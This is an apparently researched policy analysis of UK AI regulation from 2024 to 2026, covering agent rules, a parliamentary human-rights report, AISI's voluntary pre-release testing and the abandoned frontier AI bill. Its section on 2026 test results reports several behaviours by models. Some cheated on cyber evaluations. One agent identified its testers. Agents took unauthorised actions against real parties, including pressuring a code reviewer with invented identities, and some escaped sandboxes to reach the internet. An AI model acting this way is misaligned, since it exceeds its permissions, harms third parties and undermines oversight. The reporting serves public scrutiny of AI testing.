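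The case for this is reasonable in medicine. Nearly 750,000 patients' scans in the past year went more than four weeks without a report, according to the Prime Minister's Office, and demand is growing faster than the number of radiologists. If software can read some scans safely, rules that keep it out of hospitals also harm patients. Other evidence for the bill is less convincing. The briefing notes report that almost a third of leaders of British AI start-ups are considering moving abroad, but they cite a shortage of capital as well as complicated regulation.

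A sandbox can also relax only existing rules, so it would not help a regulator that lacks power over a developer. A successful trial could end with fewer legal protections than before. Much depends on who judges success and whether Parliament can properly scrutinise a permanent change before it takes effect.

### The November 2026 letter on personal AI agents

Personal AI agents, which act on behalf of consumers, are a good test of the sector-based system because they cross so many sector boundaries. An agent might compare broadband deals, choose one, give the company the customer's details and pay the bill. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) gives Meta's Muse as an example of a personal agent.

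The four regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) had anticipated the overlap in *The Future of Agentic AI*, published in March 2026. The paper describes a shift from AI as a tool to AI that acts for its user. According to Lewis Silkin, one of its examples is a retail assistant that could raise concerns for all four regulators at once. A misleading recommendation would be a matter for the CMA, and an unexpected disclosure of personal data would be one for the Information Commission. The FCA would be concerned if the assistant offered credit or handled payments, and Ofcom would be concerned if it exposed users to harmful content on a service that the Online Safety Act covers.

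The regulators followed this on 30 October with a joint DRCF statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal agents. They wrote that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it".

On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) published a letter to four ministers: the Chancellor, the culture secretary, the business secretary and Narayan, the minister for AI. It updated them on the regulators' joint work and set out what the regulators expected of firms bringing agents to market. The regulators clearly wanted those firms to read it too.

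They complained that some firms had talked to them at an early stage but that engagement "has not been consistently early or open". KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*, which draws on two published summaries, gives the main expectations:

- Before launch, a firm must meet its legal obligations and check whether its service needs authorisation or registration.
- It must assess the risks and put safeguards in place, particularly against fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data, and misleading information or decisions.
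- Users must stay in control and understand the risks that are specific to agents.
- Agents must not undermine the resilience of the systems they connect to.
- A firm that changes its product must assess it again, and keep talking to regulators after launch.

The regulators also said that banks, telecoms companies and others that make deals with agent providers keep their existing obligations to customers who act through an agent. A bank, for example, would still have to meet its duties on fraud if a customer's agent had set up the payment.

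The letter created no new law, but a firm that launches a carelessly made product can no longer claim that it did not know the existing rules applied. The regulators said that they would not hesitate to use their powers. A week later, the FCA set out its own expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), addressing them to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. This suggests that it expects agents to come from companies it does not usually supervise.

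The letter also showed a limit on the regulators' powers. They asked firms to approach them "early and openly" because no general law requires a company to notify regulators before it releases an agent. Some agents will need the FCA's permission, and regulators can demand information from companies in many circumstances. But a company that thinks its product needs no authorisation can launch it before speaking to a regulator. The four regulators were in effect asking firms to volunteer the kind of advance notice that the MHRA gets by law for medical devices.

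Public services are another gap. Loosemore argues that the regulators naturally concentrated on consumers, and that no senior figure in government had published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. An agent that fills in a benefit claim wrongly could cost someone far more than one that picks the wrong broadband deal. It is unclear which of the four regulators, if any, would be responsible for correcting the mistake.

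### What MPs and peers found

On 14 September, two months before the letter, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which examined the whole system and concluded that it does not protect people adequately. The committee has six MPs and six peers, drawn from the main parties and the independent crossbenchers. It opened its inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten sessions with witnesses, including regulators, campaigners, lawyers, technology companies and Narayan.

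The committee heard about AI that made sexualised fake images of women and girls, and about systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Other witnesses described profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and facial recognition used in public places without consent. This evidence shows what can go wrong, but is less useful for judging how often it does. The committee's legal argument does not depend much on frequency, because it concerns what the law lets people do once they have suffered harm.

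The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) identifies problems at each stage of an AI system's life. It explains that existing laws apply mainly when someone uses a system, which leaves users rather than designers responsible. Regulators generally cannot test a system before release, or prevent its release if they think the risk unacceptable. AISI can test models, but only with the developer's agreement. The MHRA's rules make medical devices a partial exception, but there is no equivalent for software that sifts job applicants.

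People often do not know that an AI system has affected them, and even if they find out, they may not be able to discover why it produced a particular result. The government's hypothetical Ms Smith, who was rejected for a job by discriminatory software, would first have to suspect the software and then find evidence against it. The committee also thought that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, which are often smaller and less able to find or fix a fault. It rejected the idea that having a "human in the loop" is enough to make human involvement meaningful, a problem that the 2025 Act left unresolved.

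It can be hard to get redress when an AI system goes wrong. It may be unclear who is legally liable, and one faulty system can repeat the same mistake across many organisations before anyone notices. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also examined whether regulators have the money and technical expertise to respond, and found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI. When it questioned the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Information Commission and Ofcom, the chair remarked that all three had remits that included AI but none focused exclusively on it, according to the committee's transcript.

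Some of these complaints are about British regulation in general rather than AI. Some people could not afford to sue an employer long before employers used software to choose staff. But AI makes this problem worse in at least two ways, by hiding the reason for a decision and by letting one developer's mistake affect thousands of people whose cases look unrelated.

### A single regulator and duties along the supply chain

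*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee made 20 formal recommendations. The main one is a dedicated AI bill that sorts systems by risk, with lighter obligations for low-risk uses such as shopping and planning social events. The committee wants Parliament to put broad principles in the Act and leave the details to codes of practice, which are quicker to update. The bill would also give full effect to the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Britain has signed but not ratified.

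The duties along the supply chain directly address Ms Smith's problem. Each company that designs, develops or deploys a high-risk system would have to carry out due diligence by looking for risks to human rights and acting on them. How much a company had to do would depend on its role and the seriousness of the risk. The foreign developer of the model might have to check its training data for bias, the British software company test the finished product on realistic applications, and the accountancy firm monitor the results.

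Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. The committee would ban some practices outright, including subliminal techniques and using AI to infer people's emotions, with a public consultation on the exact list. Organisations would have to tell people when they used AI in ways that could significantly affect them, and explain what they used it for. The committee also wants Parliament to strengthen the rules on automated decisions.

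Its most far-reaching proposal is a ban on developing or supplying AI powerful enough to do grave damage on a large scale, for instance by escaping human control. It gives artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as examples. The ban would go well beyond the government's 2024 promise, which was only to regulate the most powerful models. It would be hard to enforce, because someone would have to judge before a model existed whether it would be dangerous enough to ban, and developers themselves are often surprised by what their models can do.

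The committee wants Parliament to create a single, independent AI regulator by statute to run all this. It would monitor risks, write codes of practice, receive concerns from the public and punish companies that broke the rules. Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, said it should have "the teeth to ensure enforcement".

The government rejected a new AI regulator in 2023 because it thought one would get in the way of existing bodies, and that objection still has some force. If a bank's AI discriminated against borrowers, the new regulator, the FCA, the Information Commission and the Equality and Human Rights Commission might all have grounds to investigate. The case for a new regulator is stronger where no existing body has clear responsibility, such as for developers' conduct before release. A law could give it power over that conduct and leave the bank to the FCA, but Parliament would have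 to define the boundary carefully to avoid adding to the fragmentation that the committee complains about.

### The government's position

Some witnesses doubted that the government had much interest in the harms the committee studied. One told the committee in October 2025 that the government's AI opportunities plan was ambitious about adoption but contained little action on risk and "no mention of human rights", according to a UK Parliament transcript. Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights* reports that experts also warned that a "deregulatory" approach would not deal with harms that can spread widely. The committee itself wrote that although the government had concentrated on growth, it had also taken important steps to reduce some risks, especially to national security.

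The committee questioned executives from Meta and Microsoft alongside Narayan on 25 February 2026, and technology companies told it they would welcome more consistent standards around the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. A company can want this and still oppose a separate British law, because it would add another set of rules to follow.

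The report does not bind ministers. Rijo notes that they had two months to reply, so the deadline was mid-November. When the committee published the report, their stated policy was still to work through existing regulators. In a letter to a different committee nine days later, Narayan did not rule out a new regulator or duties on developers, but did not commit the government to either.

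## Testing frontier models by agreement with their developers

AISI partly fills the gap in pre-release testing that the joint committee complained about. It tests many of the most capable models before their public release, sometimes with their safeguards switched off. But it depends on developers' cooperation, and in September 2026 Anthropic launched a major model that AISI had not been able to test.

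### Promises made at summits

The arrangement dates from the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. Ministers had encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies beforehand, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). At the summit, a group of governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should have a role in testing new models, both before and after release. The agreement was political and had no legal force. Even so, AISI reported as early as February 2024 that it had begun testing unreleased models.

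Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to explain how it would measure severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. However, the companies set their own thresholds, and they promised only to consider external evaluations "as appropriate". These included any by a company's home government, which for most of the leading developers is that of the United States.

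Companies are still making commitments of this kind. On 4 December 2026 King Charles presented principles developed with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. One is that humans should stay responsible for the most consequential decisions. The Ditchley Foundation, which helped run the discussions, said the principles were not intended to prescribe a regulatory system (*King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

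### A narrower remit and a larger staff

In February 2025, ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and narrowed its work. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute later called this "a clearer, more focused remit".

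The drawback of the change is that AISI, which probably sees more of how frontier models behave than any British regulator does, is not looking for the kind of bias that would lose Ms Smith a job. It has kept some wider interests, and since the change of name it has published research on whether chatbots misinform voters and on what makes chatbots flatter their users.

AISI had just over 30 researchers in May 2024. By October 2026 it had more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). The government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI, and Bloomberg describes the institute as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). AISI also runs a grant programme with outside partners,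 worth £27 million by February 2026, for research on making AI systems behave as people intend.

AISI has shown that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a low-budget test can make a model look less dangerous than it is. The institute warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

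### How a model reaches the testers

AISI arranges access with each company separately. It signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and one with Microsoft in May 2026. The Microsoft agreement covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. AISI also has continuing voluntary collaborations with OpenAI and Anthropic. It said in 2024 that it gives priority to models likely to match or surpass the best available. It tests some of these models again after release.

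AISI does not need permission to test an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 it and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an assessment of China's Kimi K3. But a developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them, so a worrying test result comes too late to keep the model out of circulation.

Companies that cooperate can give AISI extensive access. AISI says that in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI provided non-public tools and details of how their safeguards work. The law firm Burges Salmon says they also provided documentation. As a trusted partner, AISI can switch off the filters that normally stop a model from helping with a cyber attack, so it can measure what the model could do if someone got past them. It could not measure this through an ordinary customer's account.

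Outside testers often have limited access, little information and not enough time, which makes their results less reliable, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They note that even the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. British law sets no minimum either, so AISI has to negotiate how long it gets with a model before launch.

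Outsiders also have difficulty telling which companies are cooperating. In January 2026, after Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to its Gemini 3 model, the government was asked in Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. There may be good reasons for this secrecy, but it means that a company can stop sharing its models without the public finding out, and that Parliament cannot easily check whether the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul are being kept.

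### Who sees the results, and who decides

AISI reports its findings to the model's developer and shares them with national security partners and counterparts abroad, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). It publishes only a selection of them. Narayan told Parliament that AISI aims to publish "where possible", so there may be findings that only the developer and a few officials know about.

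If a developer disagrees with a finding, no law settles the dispute, no tribunal can hear it, and no official can order more tests. AISI can argue its case, brief ministers and perhaps publish its results, but the developer decides whether to release the model. AISI has never claimed to certify models as safe. It has a reason to be careful about publicly embarrassing a company, because it will want early access to that company's next model.

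AISI and CAISI have helped Anthropic and OpenAI find and fix weaknesses in their systems. Testers and developers mostly want the same thing in these cases, since a company gains little from a safeguard that does not work. A finding that gave reason to postpone a launch would strain the relationship more.

### What the tests showed in 2026

AISI tests whether models can help with cyber attacks and with dangerous chemistry and biology, how well they act on their own, how easily people can override their safeguards, and how much they influence people. In December 2025 it published an overview of two years' work on more than 30 models. Testers had overridden the safeguards of every one, though this took 40 times longer than two years earlier, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

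Models have since been catching up with the tests. In April 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations. Constantin (2026) reports in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* that by early December two OpenAI tools had beaten AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours. Once models can pass a test, it no longer measures the limit of their abilities, and AISI has to build a harder one.

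Other results raise doubts about whether tests measure what they are meant to. In July, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In an experiment published in April, an agent confined to a test environment identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite precautions against this. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, which makes a good result weaker evidence that the model is safe.

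The year's most serious finding came by accident from a test in late July, when AISI was comparing two simulated networks in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, giving them access to the open internet and switching off the developers' filters. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's code reviewer, who refused.

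AISI found no evidence of real harm. It warned against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions, and could not say how far the agents understood that their targets were real. In some runs, faulty instructions had made the task look impossible unless the agent went beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

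The episode also exposed weaknesses in AISI's own precautions. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security team noticed it only on 28 July, through general monitoring of its systems, and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI had no dedicated live monitoring of this test, and it admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. It has promised tighter controls and live monitoring, and plans to have METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, review what happened. Testing a dangerous model with its safeguards off can itself be dangerous, so a law that gave AISI more access to powerful models would have to address that risk too.

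On 28 September AISI reported that in later simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted similar unauthorised attacks on software projects, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### The dispute over early access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model for testing, although comparable American organisations had. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch, according to The Next Web's summary of that report. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision at the time. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

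A fuller explanation emerged later that month. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) explains that the request reportedly covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models.

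That reasoning makes some sense for models that are very good at finding security flaws, because whoever gets them first can fix their own systems first. It was also in line with an executive order from earlier in the summer, under which companies could choose to show certain models to the US government before any other trusted partner, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. But it let Washington decide how long AISI had to wait. If a company launched a model as soon as the American review ended, AISI might have no time to test it before release.

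Some observers thought this would become normal. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called it "unserious" to base British AI strategy on AISI for more than another two years. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thought keeping models from AISI was a loss for safety in general, because he believed AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right about their capacity, Americans also learn less about the models.

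Over the next few weeks, ministers lobbied AI companies for access at a gathering that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, and lobbied the US government at the United Nations in New York. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request, so companies could again give AISI early access without defying the administration (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

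In a written statement the next day, Narayan told Parliament that the government had been working to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release, and confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation, "including Gemini 4 Argon". Argon is limited evidence of such access. It is a Google model, and the reported request had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google had also announced on 30 September that it was releasing Argon to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, according to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). AISI's evaluation was therefore under way after the limited release had been announced, although Google was still withholding the model from the general public. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent outside testing for weapons, cyber and manipulation risks.

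Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but more cautious about how long this would last. The minister told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Cooperation without obligation

The voluntary system has advantages. AISI was testing unreleased models about three months after it was founded, when a bill to give it legal powers might not have had its first debate. Companies have also shown it information that a narrowly drafted law might never have required, such as unpublished details of their safeguards. A company that feared a fine might disclose only what the law required. Narayan defended the voluntary approach in August but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

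Voluntary access depends on a company's circumstances as well as its intentions. Anthropic gave AISI unusually deep access in 2025 and an early look at Mythos in April 2026, but by September it was reportedly withholding a model at the US government's request. A British legal duty would at least have given the company a competing obligation, though it might still have complied with the US request.

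Disclosure of incidents is also largely voluntary. AISI published an account of its July accident, and in September Anthropic published a review of four cases in which its Claude models had reached the open internet during tests meant to be cut off from it. Both accounts were useful to other testers. But a developer in Britain has no general duty to tell AISI that a model has misbehaved inside the company. Other laws cover some of the consequences, such as a serious leak of personal data, which organisations must normally report to the Information Commission. On 9 October the Trump administration's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Three days later, British ministers were still considering how serious incidents and near misses could be identified and reported.

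AISI also cannot make a company act on what it finds. When the Cabinet Office announced its October security measures, Narayan told developers that could not adequately control a model's risks, "do not release the system". This was an appeal, and a company that ignored it would not have broken any law on frontier models. A company that waited could also lose customers to a competitor, which would be free to launch a similar model.

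## The promised law on the most powerful models, 2024 to 2026

Both main parties have accepted in government that appeals like Narayan's may not be enough. In February 2024 the Conservatives set out a case for binding duties on developers, and that summer Labour promised to introduce some. Neither published a bill, so the only evidence of what the law would have done comes from official papers, speeches and press reports.

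### The Conservative case for binding rules

The Conservatives' case rested partly on Ms Smith's problem, that the law tends to hold the deployer responsible for the developer's mistake, and partly on doubts about voluntary promises. In its February 2024 response, the UK government wrote that companies were competing intensely to release more capable systems, and that their commercial interests might not always match the public good. It added that promises would be much harder to rely on if more companies began building such systems. Ministers expected every country to want mandatory rules eventually, and noted that the United States was already exploring compulsory reporting for the most powerful systems.

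The government was not ready to legislate. Before introducing a law, it wanted to be satisfied that existing safeguards had become inadequate and that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks, and it wanted reason to doubt that every relevant company would keep its voluntary promises. Even then, it would act only if it had found measures that would reduce the risks significantly without unduly harming innovation and competition. These tests were demanding but public, and events could help settle some of them. For example, if a company withheld a model from AISI, that would be evidence about whether companies would keep their voluntary promises.

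The response did not settle what the duties would be. Developers might have to disclose what data they trained on, manage risks in a particular way or meet standards of corporate governance. Ministers also asked when it might be necessary to pause a model's development. They promised to explore these questions in a series of expert discussion papers and, according to the law firm Cooley's *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*, to publish an update by the end of 2024.

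*UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech*, a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing, mentions persistent rumours that the Conservatives had been working on a bill to make safety assessments compulsory. The party published no draft before the 2024 election.

### Labour's pledge

Labour's election manifesto made a firmer commitment, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The same sentence promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos. Labour has acted on the deepfake pledge. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) listed a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent among the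 government's achievements.

The King's Speech of 17 July 2024 was more tentative about frontier models. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to "place requirements on those working to ...".

"Seek to establish" commits ministers only to trying, and "appropriate" lets them decide later what the law should contain. The new wording may have been broader than the manifesto's in one respect, since duties on companies still "working to develop" a model could have begun well before its release. But this was one sentence in a speech, and ministers may not have meant anything by the difference.

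The briefing notes published with the speech described the planned bills in more detail but included no AI bill. They also did not explain what the "requirements" would be, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. Some investors were pleased, and Nathan Benaich of Air Street Capital told Reuters that AI labs would be "breathing a sigh of relief" (Coulter, *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*). Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, wanted a bill as soon as possible because companies and public services were already building these systems into their work.

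### What the bill would have done

Most of what is known about the bill comes from Peter Kyle, first as Labour's technology spokesman and then as technology secretary. In February 2024 he described a "statutory code" that would have required AI companies to share their test data. Harbottle & Lewis' *The King's Speech and the AI Bill* records that he returned to the subject at London Tech Week that June. PoliticsHome's opinion piece *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* quotes him as saying that Labour would put the voluntary codes "on a statutory footing" and make frontier labs release their safety data. He also said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

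In November 2024, Kyle, by then in office, told a Financial Times conference that he expected to legislate within a year. He said the bill would turn the existing testing agreements into legal obligations and make AISI an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. TechMarketView (2025), a technology analyst firm, describes the plan as a short bill on large language models, which would have required companies to submit their systems to AISI for testing.

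A duty to submit a model for testing is stronger than a duty to share test data. A developer that only has to share data designs and runs the tests itself, and the government reads the results. If the developer has to submit the model, AISI can run its own tests, perhaps with the safeguards switched off, and may find things the developer missed. Kyle's statements before the election were about sharing data. The press reports describe the stronger duty, and making the testing agreements binding would also create it.

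Neither duty alone would have let anyone block a release. The bill would mainly have secured AISI's access, which might have made a difference in the dispute with Washington in September 2026.

The plan for AISI is harder to assess. AISI is part of the government, and no Act sets out its functions. An Act could have protected it from a minister who wanted to close it or soften its findings, and could have given it a right to demand access to models. But a public body can be at arm's length from ministers without a right like that. A compulsory scheme would also have needed someone to punish companies that refused to cooperate. The Conservatives had insisted that AISI was not a regulator, and Labour never published a plan for who would enforce the new duties.

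| Part of the plan | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Duties only for developers of the most powerful models | Manifesto and 2024 King's Speech | Official commitment |
| Duty to share safety test data | Kyle, before the election | Labour policy in opposition |
| Existing testing agreements made binding | Kyle, November 2024 | Minister's public statement |
| AISI made an arm's-length body | Kyle, November 2024 | Minister's public statement |
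| Duty to submit models to AISI for testing | TechMarketView and other press accounts | Reported only |
| Definition of "most powerful", penalties and enforcement | None | Never published |

### Which models are the "most powerful"?

The bill's definition of the most powerful models would determine whether it covered a few companies or dozens. A company would need to know whether the law applied to it, preferably before spending heavily on training a model.

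One option is to count training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this in advance, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and how long they ran. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

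For most language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) used to process each token (a word or part of a word), multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵, calculations. V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses only 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, less than a tenth as many.

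Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish these numbers. The research group Epoch AI estimated the figure below for xAI's Grok 4, and the others follow from what the developers disclosed.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
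| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | July 2024 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

A compute threshold of 10²⁵ covers the larger Llama but not DeepSeek-V3, although V3 matched or beat that Llama on most of the tests that DeepSeek published. Parliament could cover V3 by lowering the threshold to 3 × 10²⁴, but any threshold based on compute alone that covers V3 would also cover the smaller Llama, a weaker model trained with nearly twice as much compute.

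A threshold of 10²⁶ covers only Grok 4, which is closer to the manifesto's "handful of companies". But newer models have since overtaken Grok 4, and a fixed threshold would still cover it and every later model of its size. The Conservatives had anticipated this and proposed "dynamic thresholds" that could change quickly, which probably means setting the number in regulations.

Training compute also does not capture later improvements. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a model much better at mathematics and programming, with comparatively little extra training. AISI's tests have also shown that an agent can solve harder tasks if it has more computing power while it works, and this computing power does not count as training compute.

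The alternative is to measure capability directly. The law might cover any model that can complete a particular simulated cyber attack. This is closer to what ministers are worried about, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law covers it, which is awkward when the law's purpose is to make companies submit their models for testing. A developer that wanted to avoid the law would also have a reason to test less thoroughly. Kyle seems to have had something like this in mind in February 2024, when the Guardian reported that he wanted companies to tell the government if they planned systems above a certain level of capability.

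The Conservatives proposed combining the two measures. They thought compute and benchmark results together could predict a model's capabilities reasonably well, at least for now, though this might require a range of thresholds. A law could, for example, require every developer above a fairly low compute threshold to notify the government and run a standard set of tests, and reserve the heavier duties for models that did well on them. Those duties would then apply to DeepSeek-V3 but not to the smaller Llama, whose developer would still have some paperwork to do.

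Parliament could also define the law's scope by company. California does this in part: it imposes some duties only on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company-based rule is simple to apply and can cover models that a developer uses only internally, but it would miss a small company that built a very capable model cheaply. A British law of this kind would also obviously be aimed mainly at a few large American companies, a difficulty that became more serious in 2025.

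Any of these definitions could leave out specialised models, such as one for designing proteins, if the law covered only general-purpose ones. The Conservatives thought existing regulators were more likely to have power over specialised systems, but did not rule out adding duties for their developers later.

### Why the bill never came

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which contained the reporting rules that the Conservatives had treated as a sign of where regulation was heading worldwide. British ministers then delayed their own bill so as to align with the new administration, according to TechMarketView. They reportedly worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies, and that closer scrutiny of American firms would damage relations with Washington.

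The government did not give this explanation itself. In February 2025 it said it was still refining its proposals and would launch a public consultation in due course, but it never launched one. A consultation would have made ministers publish a definition of the "most powerful" models and say what developers would have to do, without committing them to a bill. Companies and campaigners could then have argued about specific proposals.

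Copyright caused the next delay. In December 2024 ministers had opened a separate consultation on whether developers could train models on books, music and pictures without permission unless the owners opted out. Ministers favoured this, which infuriated many artists and publishers. In spring 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly held up the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which rewrote the rules on automated decisions, because peers wanted developers to disclose which works they had used.

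That June, ministers were reportedly planning a "comprehensive" AI bill in place of the short one, covering both safety and copyright. It would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which turned out to be almost a year away because the session was unusually long. TechMarketView attributes the wider scope largely to opposition to the copyright proposals. The change probably helped ministers get the data bill through, since they could tell critics that another bill was coming. But it also tied a narrow measure on testing to the much more bitter dispute over copyright.

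Kyle left the technology post in September 2025 without introducing either version, and Liz Kendall replaced him. By then Labour faced growing criticism over the pledge, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. In one of his last speeches in the job, Kyle talked about using AI to cut red tape and speed up approvals.

By March 2026 ministers had retreated on copyright and seemed to have lost interest in the original bill. That month they acknowledged that neither the creative industries nor technology companies supported their copyright proposals, as a minister later told the Lords. Hersey (2026) reports in *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* that the AI minister saw no need to give AISI more statutory powers, because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong. That position was almost the opposite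 of what Kyle had promised sixteen months earlier.

Parliament can pass an emergency law in days, but it would have to settle the problem of definition in a hurry, possibly after the harm had happened. Ordinary bills are slow. For example, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still not law more than a year after ministers introduced it.

The May 2026 King's Speech did not include any AI bill. Jones points out that ministers had instead spread digital policy across bills on subjects such as health data, policing and national security. When peers asked in July when AI regulation would come, a minister replied that the government would "legislate where we need to" and preferred rules specific to each context, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. The minister cited the Online Safety Act as an example, but Parliament passed that act under the Conservatives and it does not regulate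 how companies develop frontier models. One peer described the government's attitude as "wait and see".

### The AI Taskforce and the Burnham government

Burnham's government gave AI more prominence but did not revive the bill. Its AI Taskforce is meant to direct the government's AI strategy, spread the technology through public services and promote growth. The Cabinet Office did not mention legislation when it announced the taskforce. Lord Vallance chairs the taskforce and reports directly to the prime minister, and Narayan leads its work.

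The model is the Vaccine Taskforce, which Vallance led during the Covid-19 pandemic. The taskforce had to get a product to the public quickly, so it is a sensible precedent for bringing AI into hospitals, but a less useful one for drafting rules for the companies that supply it. AISI's move to the same part of government may help its warnings reach the prime minister, but it puts the testers close to officials whose job is to encourage people to use AI.

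At Labour's conference that autumn, Narayan argued against a bill by saying that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the power supply and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

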